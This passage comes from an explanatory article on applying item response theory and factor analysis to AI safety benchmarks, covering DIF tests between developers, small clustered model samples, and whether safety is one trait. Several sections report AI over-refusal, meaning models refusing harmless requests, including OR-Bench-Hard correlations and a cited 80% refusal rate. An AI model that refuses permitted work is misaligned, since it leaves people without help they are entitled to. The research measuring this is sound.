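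The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the threshold by the number of tests. For 398 items, the p-value must fall below 0.05 / 398, or about 0.00013, which corresponds to a chi-square of 14.7. The item in the worked example reached 2.77 and, with the same pass rates, would need about 250 models to reach 14.7. Holm's procedure also limits the chance of even one false alarm but is slightly less strict. It applies the Bonferroni threshold to the smallest p-value, divides 0.05 by 397 for the next smallest, and continues until a p-value misses its threshold. The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure is less strict still, limiting only the expected share of false alarms among the flagged items. It suits a first screening, when people will read the flagged items anyway.

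To set their threshold, Stewart and colleagues used their fitted IRT model to simulate 5,000 complete tables of responses in which no item had DIF, keeping each AI model's developer label. They recorded the largest DIF statistic in each table and used the 95th percentile of these maxima as the threshold. This works better for small groups than the textbook chi-square distribution does, because the simulated groups are the same size as the real ones. However, its accuracy depends on how well the IRT model fits the data, and Stewart and colleagues found that a single ability did not describe HarmBench well.

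Correcting for multiple tests sets a stricter threshold, which produces fewer false alarms but misses more biased items. When choosing anchors, an analyst who treats every unflagged item as an anchor will then use the missed items to build the common scale. With a few dozen models, most items will go unflagged whether or not they are biased.

### Flagged items and biased items

Even a correct flag does not prove that an item is unfair. In its introduction to DIF, ETS gives the example of a mathematics test with many algebra questions and a few geometry questions. Matching people on their total scores mostly matches them on algebra. If one group knows more geometry, the geometry questions will show DIF even though nothing is wrong with them. The same could happen on a safety benchmark with mostly direct requests for dangerous instructions and a few requests for copyrighted text.

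For this reason NAEP sends flagged items to a committee of test developers and subject specialists, who read the wording and decide whether the extra difficulty is unfairly related to group membership. Reviewers of a safety benchmark would face a similar decision. If one developer's models fail a prompt more often than equally safe models from other developers, the prompt may be ambiguous, the judge may misread that developer's style of refusal, or the models may have a real weakness that the rest of the benchmark barely tests. In the last case, but not the other two, removing the prompt would hide something that users need to know.

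## Can the statistics be trusted when the test-takers are language models?

Psychometricians developed IRT for examinations that thousands of people sit independently of one another. A safety benchmark usually has more items than test-takers, and the test-takers are related, because language models learn from overlapping text and many are modified copies of the same network. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues had 5,067 usable items but only 192 models, and Stewart and colleagues had 398 items and 81 models. Capability benchmarks often have more items than test-takers too. A textbook from the Stanford AIMS Lab mentions response tables of 500 items by 134 systems and 1,055 items by 72 models. By comparison, *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (2026) gives the classical recommendation of at least 200 test-takers for the two-parameter model.

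### More items than models

A shortage of models makes the estimates for items less precise, and it affects them much more than the estimates for models. Under the two-parameter model, one response provides a²P(1 − P) units of information, where a is the item's discrimination and P is the chance of passing. The standard error is 1 divided by the square root of the total information. When a model has even odds of passing an item with discrimination 1.5, its response provides 1.5² × 0.25 = 0.56 units about each of the model's ability and the item's difficulty. If a model answers 520 such items, the length of AdvBench, the standard error of its ability estimate is 0.06. If 192 such models answer an item, the standard error of its difficulty estimate is 0.10, which is still small.

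Standard errors become a problem when the analyst divides the models into groups. For the 21 OpenAI models and 11 Anthropic models that Stewart and colleagues compared, they would be 0.29 and 0.40. The item's difficulty would have to differ between the two developers by about one standard deviation of ability to be significant at the 5% level, before correcting for testing hundreds of items.

These are best cases, because most models do not have a 50% chance of passing most items. If 95% of 192 models pass an item, only about ten fail it, and the estimate of the item's discrimination depends heavily on where those ten lie on the ability scale.

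The small errors for ability estimates also depend on the assumption that items are independent once ability is known. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) points out that this assumption can fail even though a model has no memory of one item when it answers the next. Items that paraphrase each other or reward the same narrow trick still tend to be passed or failed together. A benchmark with 500 rewordings of 50 requests therefore provides less information than one with 500 independent items.

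### Why discrimination estimates run to infinity

Suppose four models have abilities −1, −0.5, 0.5 and 1, and the two weaker ones fail an item of difficulty 0 while the two stronger ones pass it. The probability of these responses is 0.21 if the item's discrimination is 1, 0.84 if it is 5, and 0.9999 if it is 20. The maximum likelihood estimate is the discrimination that makes the responses most probable. No such value exists here, because raising the discrimination always makes them more probable.

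An item with a true discrimination of only 1.5 would produce this clean split 31% of the time. With eight models, two at each ability, the probability falls to just under 10%. In larger pools, items of medium difficulty rarely split this cleanly by chance, but an easy item that only the two or three weakest models fail still splits the whole pool perfectly. Difficulty estimates can diverge in the same way when nearly every model passes or nearly all fail.

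The usual remedy is regularisation, which adds a prior, an assumption made before seeing the responses about which values are plausible. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues placed a log-normal prior on each item's discrimination and a normal prior on its intercept, −ab. For example, if the prior on discrimination has a median of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.5 on the logarithmic scale, the estimate for the four-model item is about 1. This estimate is usable, but with so few models it comes almost entirely from the prior.

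A prior on discrimination alone may not be enough. *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* describes fitting a two-parameter model to data from 15 language models, with constraints only on the discriminations. The discriminations stayed below 1.7, but the fit never converged, and the difficulties ran from −31.9 to 25.2 on a scale where most values should lie within a few units of zero. The one-parameter model converged on the same data and preserved the original ranking.

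### The largest calibration so far

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues published their analysis in August 2026. Two of them are independent researchers, and two work at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI. They accessed the models through OpenRouter, a service that offers many companies' models. They began with 5,255 items and removed 188 that had no valid responses or no variation between models. They had complete responses on all eight benchmarks for 169 of the models.

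To test their priors, they divided the models at random into two halves and fitted each half separately. They picked the 25 items with the highest discrimination in the first half and checked how much of that discrimination the same items kept in the second. The averages over ten random divisions were:

| Benchmark | Discrimination kept without priors | With priors |
|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 28% | 68% |
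| HarmBench | 38% | 76% |

Without priors, most of the apparent quality of the "best" items was luck. Picking the items with the highest estimates selects for large overestimates as well as for quality, and those overestimates do not recur in the second half.

Priors improve the result partly because they pull the estimates from both halves towards the same value. A prior strong enough to give every item identical discrimination would produce a score of 100% on this check but leave the analyst with no information about which items are better. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues report that their priors left most of the estimates unchanged, which is evidence that their priors were not that strong.

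It is less clear that the items need separate discriminations. Likelihood-ratio tests rejected the one-parameter model, but on seven of the eight benchmarks it scored better on the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which penalises extra parameters heavily. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues attribute the BIC result to the size of the penalty and point to the wide spread in the fitted discriminations. However, the split-half check shows that some of that spread must be noise.

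### Models that share weights and developers

The 192 models also amount to far fewer than 192 independent test-takers. Alibaba supplied 36 of them, Mistral AI 19, OpenAI 17 and Google 16, so four developers account for nearly half. Models from different developers can also be related, since the list includes a DeepSeek model and several Nous Research models built on Meta's Llama. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues also found two catalogue entries whose results differed from each other on 8.0–9.4% of items, slightly less often than either entry's results differed between repeated runs, so the two names probably refer to the same model.

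Other collections contain even more duplication. *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?* (2026) found that its 1,000 models from a public leaderboard included 869 distinct models and only 50 combinations of base family and size. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (2025) found that 21 public models with the Llama-7B architecture fell into six unrelated families.

Related models also make similar mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared more than 350 models and found that errors were more strongly correlated between models with the same provider, the same base architecture or similar sizes. On one leaderboard, when two models both answered a question wrongly, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. The study used capability tests, but there is little reason to expect refusals to be more independent, since developers often reuse safety training from one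 model to the next.

Survey statisticians have a formula for how much such clustering reduces the effective sample size. If N test-takers come in clusters of m, and members of a cluster have a correlation of r, they provide about as much information as N / (1 + (m − 1)r) independent test-takers. For instance, 192 models in families of six, with a correlation of 0.5 within families after accounting for ability, are equivalent to about 55 independent models. The true standard errors would be nearly twice as large as those the software reports.

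Clustering can also shift the estimates themselves. If 100 versions of Llama fail a prompt because of something in Llama's original training, the prompt looks harder than it is for other models, and adding more versions of Llama makes this worse. *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?* describes the duplication as harmless for item parameters with a thousand models, although it inflates anything counted over models. That description is too generous if model families have such quirks. *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* (2026) gives some evidence that they do. Among models with similar average scores, estimated abilities fell into several bands, one of them made up mostly of models derived from Mistral's.

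Clustering is most serious for tests of differential item functioning (DIF) between developers, because each developer is both a cluster and a group being compared. In the earlier Mantel-Haenszel example, doubling the pool of 60 models lowered the p-value from 0.10 to about 0.01. The p-value would fall just as far if the second 60 models were copies of the first, even though copies add no new evidence.

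Stewart and colleagues acknowledge that clustering may have inflated the DIF they found between OpenAI and Anthropic. Their simulated threshold does not solve this, because the simulation's IRT model generates each language model's responses independently once ability is fixed. Their flags can still describe these 32 models accurately, but they are much weaker evidence about how the two companies' next models will behave.

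### One response or ten

Human examinees usually answer each question once, but a tester can send a prompt to a language model as often as the budget allows. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues sent each prompt once, at temperature zero, which removes deliberate randomness from the output, but some variation remained. When they repeated the collection for a sample of services, the median service's score changed on 2.8% of Do-Not-Answer items and on 25% of TruthfulQA items, where a small change in wording can move an answer across the judge's threshold.

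Zhang and colleagues used higher temperatures and sent each prompt ten times. They chose ten based on a simulation in which a single ability determined every model's chance of a safe response. They then applied principal component analysis, in which the first component is the dimension that accounts for the most variance. That component captured only 24% of the variance with one generation per prompt, 73% with ten and more than 85% with thirty.

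The reason is sampling error. If a model responds safely to a prompt 70% of the time, a single response estimates that rate with a standard error of 46 percentage points, and averaging ten responses reduces the error to 14. A tester who looks at single responses could easily mistake this noise for evidence that the benchmark measures many different things.

The 24% is a bigger concern for principal components than for IRT, which models each response as partly random. It also does not apply directly to data collected at temperature zero, where fewer responses flip. But in such data, a prompt that draws an unsafe response 30% of the time in ordinary use may appear perfectly safe.

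Sampling more responses from each model does not make up for having too few models. Zhang and colleagues collected 1.9 million responses, but from only 16 base models. More responses measure those models' behavior on each prompt more precisely, but a prompt's estimated discrimination (how well it distinguishes between models) still depends on how those 16 happen to differ.

### Whether sampling settings count as test-takers

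Zhang and colleagues got 61 test-takers from 16 models by running most of the models at four settings, with temperatures from 0.4 to 1.3. They argue that the settings share a core safety profile but still add useful information. Individual responses varied between settings of the same model, with chance-corrected agreement ranging from 0.48 to 0.76, where 1 is perfect agreement.

Ability hardly varied between settings of the same model. Two settings differed by 0.044 on average, whereas two different models with almost the same rate of unsafe responses differed by 0.465. The correlation within a model was 0.997. With that correlation and an average of 3.8 settings per model, the clustering formula gives 61 / 3.8, or 16 effective test-takers. For estimating how models differ in ability, the extra settings are therefore repeat measurements and should not count as separate test-takers.

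To check whether their results depended on the extra settings, Zhang and colleagues refitted the data with one setting for each of the 16 base models. The ranking of abilities was almost identical (rank correlation 0.993), no model moved by more than one place, and the share of models that were least safe in English was 37.5% instead of 36.1%. This is good evidence that the repeated settings did not distort the ranking, but it does not show that 16 models are enough, because both fits used the same 16.

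The refit also moved the ability estimates by 0.584 on average but did not change their order. An ability of 1 in one fit is therefore not the same as an ability of 1 in another unless the two scales are linked.

### Objections to psychometrics for AI

Sühr and colleagues object mainly to giving language models tests that psychologists calibrated on people, such as personality inventories and intelligence tests. The central part of this objection does not apply to safety benchmarks, because Fonseca Rivera and colleagues estimated every item's properties from language models. But Sühr and colleagues also raise two questions that still apply. They ask whether a model corresponds to one person or to a whole population, since instructions can make it answer like many different people. They also ask what a representative sample of models would be, when the roughly 4,500 on one public leaderboard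 descend from very few originals and the field changes quickly.

No one has settled these questions. A national examination board can define its population as the pupils in a certain year and then draw a sample. But the 192 models on Fonseca Rivera and colleagues' list came from what one service offered, so there is no clear population to which a standard error computed from them applies.

One reply is to stop treating benchmarks as measurements and use them only to rank models. Sühr and colleagues attribute this view to the machine-learning researcher Moritz Hardt. They agree that rankings often stay the same when someone rebuilds a test from new examples, even though the scores change. But they add that this stability depends on the models having trained on the same data, which competing companies' models have not.

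Benchmark makers can also rely on broad coverage. *Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology* (2025) explains that language models do not tire, so a benchmark can include thousands of items to try to represent everything of interest, and a plain average then needs no theory of ability. The paper adds that no set of items, however large, can be proved to represent the whole target.

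Truong and colleagues answer the sceptics with practical results from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Psychometric checks flagged about 8.8% of the items as faulty, and removing them moved DeepSeek-R1 from ninth place to second among 11 models. Using the statistics this way requires little trust in them, because a person can read a flagged item and see whether the answer key is wrong.

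Some psychometricians who work on AI are more cautious. Preston Botter, one of Stewart's co-authors, published a list of eight open problems in 2026. Citing that list, Stewart and colleagues say no one has established how well estimating items separately for each developer, or choosing anchors, works in small groups of related models. They say the problem also applies to their own simpler tests.

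### Which uses survive

Ranking models by ability on a long benchmark is fairly safe. Zhang and colleagues' ability estimates from one-parameter and two-parameter item response models correlated at 0.977, so errors in discrimination had little effect on them. Any fault that affects the whole benchmark, such as a biased judge, still affects the ranking.

Short tests also work, at least for models like those used for calibration. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues chose items using three-quarters of their models (the calibration set) and tried them on the remaining quarter. A 25-item test of refusal had an error of 0.047, compared with 0.062 for 25 random items, but for another ability they measured, the chosen items were barely better than random ones (0.065 against 0.067). They divided the models at random, so the held-out models usually had close relatives in the calibration set.

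Zhang and colleagues ran a harder check by holding out whole model families. They measured accuracy as the chance that a prediction ranks a safe response above an unsafe one. When they held out random responses, IRT scored 0.939 and the best simple alternative scored 0.894. When they held out all of one developer's models, IRT fell to 0.834, below the 0.863 scored by a plain average for each prompt in each language. Part of the fall is unavoidable, since an analyst can't estimate the ability of models with no responses, but IRT gave no advantage in the case where a tester would most want to predict.

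Difficulty estimates are more trustworthy than discrimination estimates. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) compared ways of choosing items for short versions of two capability benchmarks. Choosing by difficulty alone preserved the rankings well. Also considering discrimination lowered the rank correlation by about 0.02 on one benchmark and 0.10 to 0.11 on the other. For safety items, it is therefore reasonable to sort prompts into easy, medium and hard with one or two hundred models, but risky to identify the 25 most discriminating prompts, even with priors.

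Claims that a particular item is biased against a particular developer are the least reliable, since they rest on a dozen or two related models in each group. The flags can only help an analyst decide which prompts to read. The item parameters also can't be reused indefinitely. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues say that theirs are specific to the models they tested and that future models will need a new calibration.

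## Do safety benchmarks measure one trait or several?

Matching models on ability assumes that the benchmark measures a single ability. If it mixes two traits, fair items can look biased. In ETS's example, this can happen to the geometry questions on a test that is mostly algebra.

Suppose a benchmark has 300 direct requests for dangerous help and 100 requests to reproduce copyrighted text. Developer A's models pass 90% of the direct requests and 30% of the copyright requests, while developer B's pass 80% and 60%. Both developers' models pass 300 of the 400 items, so an analyst who matches on total score puts them in the same band. Within that band, A's odds of passing a direct request are 2.25 times B's, and B's odds of passing a copyright request are 3.5 times A's. On the ETS scale these ratios come to −1.9 and +2.9, both large enough for category C. With enough models the analyst would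 flag every item, although A's models are simply better on direct requests and B's on copyright requests.

### Factor analysis and multidimensional IRT

Factor analysis looks for a small number of underlying dimensions, called factors, that could explain why scores rise and fall together. The analyst starts by correlating the scores on every pair of benchmarks across the models. Suppose two refusal benchmarks correlate at 0.8 with each other, as do two truthfulness benchmarks, but each refusal benchmark correlates at 0.1 with each truthfulness benchmark.

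The eigenvalues of this correlation table show how much variation each successive dimension accounts for. They add up to the number of benchmarks. Here they are 2.0, 1.6, 0.2 and 0.2, so the first dimension accounts for 50% of the variation and the second for 40%. If all four benchmarks correlated at 0.8, the eigenvalues would be 3.4, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.2, and one dimension would be enough.

Real data are rarely this clear, so analysts use several rules to decide how many factors to keep. One is to add factors until fit indices such as CFI and RMSEA are acceptable. Another, parallel analysis, keeps only the factors whose eigenvalues are larger than those from random data of the same size. Analysts then estimate loadings, which show how strongly each benchmark depends on each factor, and name the factors based on their own interpretation of the loadings.

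Multidimensional IRT does something similar with single items. It gives each model several abilities and each item a discrimination for each ability:

P(pass) = σ(a₁θ₁ + a₂θ₂ + d).

The constant d sets how easy the item is. Suppose a model has abilities θ₁ = 2 and θ₂ = −1, and all items have d = 0. The model passes an item that depends only on the first ability, with a₁ = 1.5, with probability σ(3) = 0.95. If the item depends only on the second ability, with a₂ = 1.5, the probability is σ(−1.5) = 0.18. No single ability value could describe this model well on both items.

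An exploratory fit lets every item depend on every ability, while a confirmatory fit tests an assignment of items to abilities that the analyst chose beforehand. Adding abilities always improves the fit to the data used to make it, so a fairer test is to hold out some responses and check how well the fitted model predicts them. A common measure of the error is log-loss, the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the actual response. Lower is better, and giving every outcome a probability of 50% results in a log-loss of 0.693.

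### Three factors across eight benchmarks

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues fitted a separate two-parameter model to each of their eight benchmarks, then ran a factor analysis on the resulting ability estimates. They used the 134 models with a valid score on every item. One factor explained 47% of the variance, two explained 69% and three explained 77%. With one factor, the fit was very poor (RMSEA 0.32). CFI was 0.88 with two factors and 0.97 with three; the usual minimum is 0.95.

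They kept three factors and named them as follows:

| Factor | Benchmarks | Judges |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal strictness | HarmBench, SORRY-Bench, AHB; OR-Bench-Hard in reverse | language models |
| Truthfulness | TruthfulQA, Do-Not-Answer | text-comparison program; classifier |
| Contextual harm | AdvBench, Health-ORSC | phrase matching for both |

The Adversarial Humanities Benchmark (AHB) tests whether models still refuse harmful requests when the writing style changes. Refusal strictness had almost no correlation with truthfulness (0.01) but a correlation of 0.65 with contextual harm.

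The evidence for at least two factors is much stronger than the evidence for exactly three. One version of parallel analysis kept three factors and another kept two. RMSEA never reached the usual level for a close fit. A three-factor solution also has 21 free loadings to reproduce only 28 correlations, so a good CFI is fairly easy to get.

As a check, Fonseca Rivera and colleagues fitted multidimensional IRT directly to 5,055 items and predicted the responses of held-out models. Adding a second ability raised the log-likelihood of those responses by 14,718, adding a third raised it by 6,794, and adding a fourth raised it by 2,286. BIC was best with two abilities. The researchers treat "at least two" as the robust conclusion.

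The factors' names are less certain than their number. In a forum post about the work, Fonseca Rivera and colleagues say that they carefully "eyeballed" the loadings to choose the names, and that the names need more validation. "Truthfulness" is an odd name for a factor that includes Do-Not-Answer, a benchmark that rewards models for refusing harmful requests.

### Could the third factor come from the scoring?

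The third factor consists entirely of AdvBench and Health-ORSC, the only two of the eight benchmarks scored by phrase matching. This method looks for phrases like "I cannot", so it may miss a refusal that politely changes the subject, and it may count a reply as a refusal when the model apologises and then helps anyway. If models differ in how they phrase refusals, that alone will make two benchmarks scored this way correlate.

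Fonseca Rivera and colleagues do not test this possibility. Their checks on the number of factors and the extraction method all use the same scores, so none of them would reveal a scoring artefact. The factor's correlation of 0.65 with refusal strictness does not rule one out either, because phrase matching detects many real refusals.

Al Hasan and Biswas's comparison of two judges gives some reason to take the artefact seriously. The judges' results correlated at 0.990 for over-refusal but at only 0.356 for harmful compliance, so changing the judge can considerably reorder scores on harmful requests.

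The name "contextual harm" does not obviously fit the two benchmarks. AdvBench consists mostly of short, direct instructions to do something harmful, with little context. *Health-ORSC-Bench* (2026), the source of the Health-ORSC items, was built mainly to measure over-refusal. It contains harmless prompts made by paraphrasing harmful health prompts, and a separate set of toxic prompts. According to its abstract, models optimised for safety often refuse up to 80% of the hard harmless prompts. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues used 200 items from the benchmark but do not say which set they came from, so it is unclear whether a high score means sensible caution or over-refusal.

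Fonseca Rivera and colleagues released their data, so the artefact explanation would be easy to test by rescoring the AdvBench responses with the language model that judges HarmBench. If AdvBench loaded on the refusal-strictness factor after rescoring, phrase matching would be the likely cause of the third factor. If it still loaded with Health-ORSC, the case for a separate trait would be much stronger. The finding of at least two traits does not depend on the outcome.

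### Refusing harm and answering harmless requests

The clearest result in the eight-benchmark study is that models with high ability on the refusal benchmarks, HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, tended to do badly on OR-Bench-Hard, where the right response is to answer. Ability on the two refusal benchmarks had a correlation of 0.89, while their correlations with OR-Bench-Hard were between −0.67 and −0.77.

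This makes a plain average hard to interpret. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues estimated the average of HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and OR-Bench-Hard from 25 well-chosen items. The estimated ranking of models correlated at 0.79 with the ranking from the full benchmarks. When they reversed the OR-Bench-Hard scores before averaging, the correlation rose to 0.96, because a higher score then meant more refusal on all three benchmarks. However, the reversed average measures strictness and gives models credit for refusing harmless requests, so few people would call it a measure of safety.

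Other studies disagree about how general the trade-off is. *BioTIER* (2026) reports that the original OR-Bench study found a strong correlation across 32 models between blocking toxic prompts and wrongly refusing harmless ones. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) tested 72 models and found a correlation of −0.099, indistinguishable from zero, between carrying out harmful instructions and refusing harmless ones.

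The choice of harmless prompts may explain part of this disagreement. OR-Bench-Hard uses harmless requests that look harmful, so a cautious model has many chances to wrongly refuse. In the robot study, 44 of the 72 models refused fewer than 10% of the harmless instructions, which suggests that most of them did not look dangerous. Al Hasan and Biswas also found that over-refusal depends on the benchmark. Llama-3-8B refused 11.12% of the safe prompts in OR-Bench but only 4.22% of those in XSTest, a benchmark that pairs safe and unsafe prompts. Several other models refused more on XSTest. But their near-zero correlation between over-refusal and unsafe responses came from OR-Bench itself, so the choice of prompts can't be the whole explanation. The small variation among their models may also have hidden a trade-off.

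### HarmBench under closer inspection

Finding separate traits across eight benchmarks is less surprising than finding them within one. In October 2026 Stewart and colleagues asked whether HarmBench alone measures a single tendency to refuse harmful requests. They used the HELM Safety results for 81 models and chose HarmBench because nearly every model passed the other relevant datasets.

Of the 398 usable items, 199 are direct harmful requests (standard items), 99 are harmful requests placed inside a longer scenario (contextual items), and 100 are requests to reproduce copyrighted text. Two language models graded each response on a five-point scale, and Stewart and colleagues counted a response as a pass only if both gave it full marks.

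They hid a fifth of the responses, fitted the rest, and predicted the hidden ones, repeating this with five different splits. In the three-ability versions, each kind of item had its own ability. The average log-losses were:

| IRT model | One ability | Three abilities |
|---|---|---|
| One-parameter (Rasch) | 0.330 | 0.263 |
| Two-parameter | 0.470 | 0.258 |
| Three-parameter | 0.322 | 0.261 |

The best result with three abilities was 0.258, compared with 0.322 for the best with one. The typical probability given to the true outcome rose from about 72% to about 77%. The improvement appeared in all five splits. Seven abilities, one for each of HarmBench's harm topics, did about equally well at 0.255, so the number of traits remains unclear.

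The 0.470 for the two-parameter model with one ability is not a fair baseline. The Rasch model is a special case of the two-parameter model, so the two-parameter model should fit the training data at least as well. Yet Stewart and colleagues report an AIC of 25,806 for the two-parameter fit and 17,158 for the Rasch fit, where lower is better. AIC is −2 times the log-likelihood plus 2 for each parameter. Without that penalty, the values are 24,052 for the two-parameter fit and 16,200 for the Rasch fit, so the two-parameter model fitted its training data much worse. Either the software failed to find the best solution or its priors pulled the estimates away from it.

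The conclusion does not depend on that number. Three abilities also outperform one under the Rasch and three-parameter models, by more than 0.06 in each case.

Most of the separation seems to come from copyright. Estimated abilities on standard and contextual items correlated at 0.785, but ability on copyright items correlated with these at only 0.451 and 0.603, respectively. Stewart and colleagues offer the plausible explanation that reproducing a song lyric depends largely on whether the model memorised it in training. A model that never learned the words can therefore pass without refusing the request.

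To test whether the copyright items explained all of the earlier gain, Stewart and colleagues removed them and compared one ability with two. Log-loss fell from 0.293 with one ability to 0.278 with two, again in all five splits. This is evidence of some further structure, but the gain is less than a quarter of the earlier one. It also comes only from the two-parameter model, which had performed badly with one ability on the full set. Stewart and colleagues did not report Rasch or three-parameter results without the copyright items, and either model might have made up the 0.015 difference with one ability.

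These findings concern HELM's version of the test. Stanford AIMS's catalogue entry *HarmBench* notes that HELM sends each request directly, while the original benchmark wraps requests in 16 kinds of attack and uses a different judge. Resistance to attacks could involve traits that direct requests do not measure.

### From 13 flagged items to one

Stewart and colleagues then compared OpenAI's models with Anthropic's. The two developers had similar pass rates, 86.6% and 88.9%. The researchers matched the models first on one overall ability and then separately on the ability for each kind of item. They used two thresholds, a strict one that allows for testing many items and an ordinary 5% threshold for each item:

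| Items tested | Number of items | Mantel-Haenszel flags, strict | Logistic flags, strict | Mantel-Haenszel flags, ordinary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All, matched on one ability | 398 | 13 | 17 | 94 |
| Standard, matched on standard ability | 199 | 0 | 2 | 27 |
| Contextual, matched on contextual ability | 99 | 1 | 0 | 16 |
| Copyright, matched on copyright ability | 100 | 0 | 0 | 7 |

The number of items flagged by the strict Mantel-Haenszel test fell from 13 to one. One explanation is the mixture of traits described at the start of this section. If one developer's models are better at avoiding copyrighted text and the other's are better at refusing dangerous requests, matching on the overall score creates false signs of DIF, which matching on the relevant ability removes.

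The same fall could happen if the developer differences were real. Suppose the judges misread one developer's usual way of declining copyright requests, making all 100 items harder for its models. Matching on the copyright score would then hide the bias, because the score itself would be biased. Stewart and colleagues acknowledge this problem and do not claim that there are no real differences.

Stewart and colleagues' main model is the two-parameter model. If they used its one-ability version, which fitted badly, to set the ability bands and simulated thresholds for the overall score, some of the 13 flags may also reflect poor matching.

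At the ordinary threshold, flags fall less sharply, from 94 to 50, where chance alone would produce about 20. The copyright items are close to the chance level, with 7 flags where 5 would be expected, but the standard and contextual items together have 43 where 15 would be expected. Some of this excess may come from the close relationships among each developer's models. Still, these results do not yet show that sorting the items into three kinds removes the differences between OpenAI and Anthropic. When the researchers sorted the items by topic instead, cybercrime still had two flags by the strict Mantel-Haenszel test and four by the logistic one.

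### The case for a single dimension

Zhang and colleagues, by contrast, found that safety was mainly one-dimensional, meaning that models that refused one kind of harm generally refused the others. Their 315 prompts came from MultiJail, a multilingual benchmark that Yue Deng and others published in 2024. The first eigenvalue was 7.37 times the second, well above the ratio of 3 that they required before fitting a model with a single ability. On XSafety, a second multilingual benchmark, the ratio was 3.31, which they call borderline.

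They also fitted a single ability and checked the residuals, the part of the results that this ability didn't explain. If a benchmark measured a separate trait for each harm topic, a model that did unexpectedly well on one weapons prompt would tend to do unexpectedly well on other weapons prompts. The average correlation between residuals was 0.027 for prompts on the same topic and 0.004 for prompts on different topics, both far below 0.2, the usual threshold for concern. This is good evidence against a separate trait for each topic, but the check would not detect a division that cuts across topics, such as one between direct requests and longer scenarios.

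Zhang and colleagues also cite work by Andy Arditi and others, who found that a single direction in a model's internal activity controls refusal. Later studies also found secondary directions. But even if all models shared a single refusal mechanism, that would not show that safety benchmarks measure one trait. Models could still differ in which topics trigger refusal, and factor analysis measures those differences.

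*Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* fitted one ability for each of six benchmarks, including HarmBench, and the rankings by ability correlated at 0.97 or higher with the rankings by ordinary score. These correlations don't show that safety is a single trait, because a single ability is close to a weighted total and would reproduce the ranking even if the total mixed several traits. The paper suggests that safety might not be one trait, since a model may resist direct requests and still be vulnerable to instructions hidden in other text.

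### Why the studies disagree

Much of the conflict disappears once the results are on the same measure. Zhang and colleagues used the ratio of the first eigenvalue to the second. Stewart and colleagues do not report this ratio, but their correlations imply one. If all 398 items depended equally strongly on their own ability, the ratio would be about 4.4. For the eight benchmarks, one factor explained 47% of the variance and the second added 22 percentage points, a ratio of roughly 2.1.

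| Data | Content | Test-takers | Ratio of first to second dimension |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiJail | harmful requests | 61 settings of 16 models | 7.4 |
| HarmBench, HELM version | harmful and copyright requests | 81 models | about 4.4 (implied) |
| XSafety | harmful requests, including attempts to hijack the model's task | 53 settings | 3.3 |
| Eight benchmarks | harmful requests, harmless requests, questions of fact | 134 models | about 2.1 (implied) |

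HarmBench would probably also count as one-dimensional under the rule of 3. The rule is met when one dimension is much larger than the next, while Stewart and colleagues tested whether extra dimensions improve predictions, and neither team ran the other's test. Both findings can be right, because a benchmark can have one dominant trait and smaller ones that are still worth modelling.

Whether a benchmark appears to measure one trait or several also depends on the content of its items. MultiJail has no copyright category and no harmless prompts for measuring over-refusal, the two kinds of content that separated most clearly elsewhere. HarmBench also looks close to one-dimensional without its copyright requests, since its two remaining abilities correlate at 0.785. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues used 296 HarmBench items, about as many as remain after removing those requests. That may be why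 their HarmBench scores agreed so well with SORRY-Bench.

The choice of models probably exaggerated the first dimension in MultiJail. Of the 61 settings, which came from five companies, 16 were versions of Grok. Rates of unsafe responses ranged from 5.3% to 28.1% for Grok and never exceeded 11.8% in the other four families. When one group is much less safe than the rest on nearly every prompt, the prompts correlate with each other, which raises the first eigenvalue. Repeating the analysis without Grok would show how much of the 7.37 depends on it.

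On present evidence, a single ability is a reasonable approximation for harmful requests, at least when the models vary widely in safety, but a poor one for a test that also includes copyright, over-refusal or truthfulness. Zhang and colleagues' use of one ability to match models across languages on MultiJail is therefore defensible, but the same approach would be hard to defend for an overall average like HELM Safety's.

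### What happens when reasoning tests are included

Factor analysis can only find traits that the chosen tests measure. *BenchMIRT* (2026), from the non-profit Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), analysed safety and reasoning benchmarks together, using 100 open-weight models and more than 34,000 questions from 16 benchmarks, ten of them from a safety suite. The analysis used no labels showing which benchmarks tested safety and which tested reasoning. It found two main dimensions, which the researchers identified as safety and general reasoning. Repeating the analysis produced the same two dimensions each time.

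WildJailbreak, one of the ten, has 2,000 harmful prompts written to get around a model's safeguards and 250 harmless ones that test for over-refusal. Results on the harmful prompts were associated with the safety dimension, but results on the harmless ones were more closely associated with general reasoning. Because harmful prompts make up eight-ninths of the benchmark, its overall score correlated strongly with safety (0.90, ignoring the sign) and barely with reasoning (0.14). The overall score is therefore a poor measure of how a model handles the harmless prompts. XSTest is split evenly between the two kinds, and its score correlated about equally with both dimensions.

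HarmBench's copyright items were also only weakly related to safety in this analysis. This supports the separation Stewart and colleagues found with different models and a different method. BBQ, another benchmark in the safety suite, tests for social stereotypes, but it correlated at 0.85 with reasoning and at only 0.06 with safety. Some of its questions require the model to keep track of who did what, so a low score may reflect confusion more than prejudice.

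In the eight-benchmark study, over-refusal looked like a side effect of strictness, but that study included no reasoning tests. Ai2's WildJailbreak result suggests that some models may refuse harmless requests because they can't tell them from harmful ones. Both explanations could be true, and two dimensions are too few to separate them. Ai2 also cautions that a different set of benchmarks could produce different dimensions. The models in its study all date from March 2025 or earlier.

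An analyst testing for DIF between developers on harmless prompts may therefore need to match the developers' models on reasoning as well as strictness. Otherwise the prompts could appear biased only because one developer's models reason less well.

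## Do safety scores mean the same thing in different languages?

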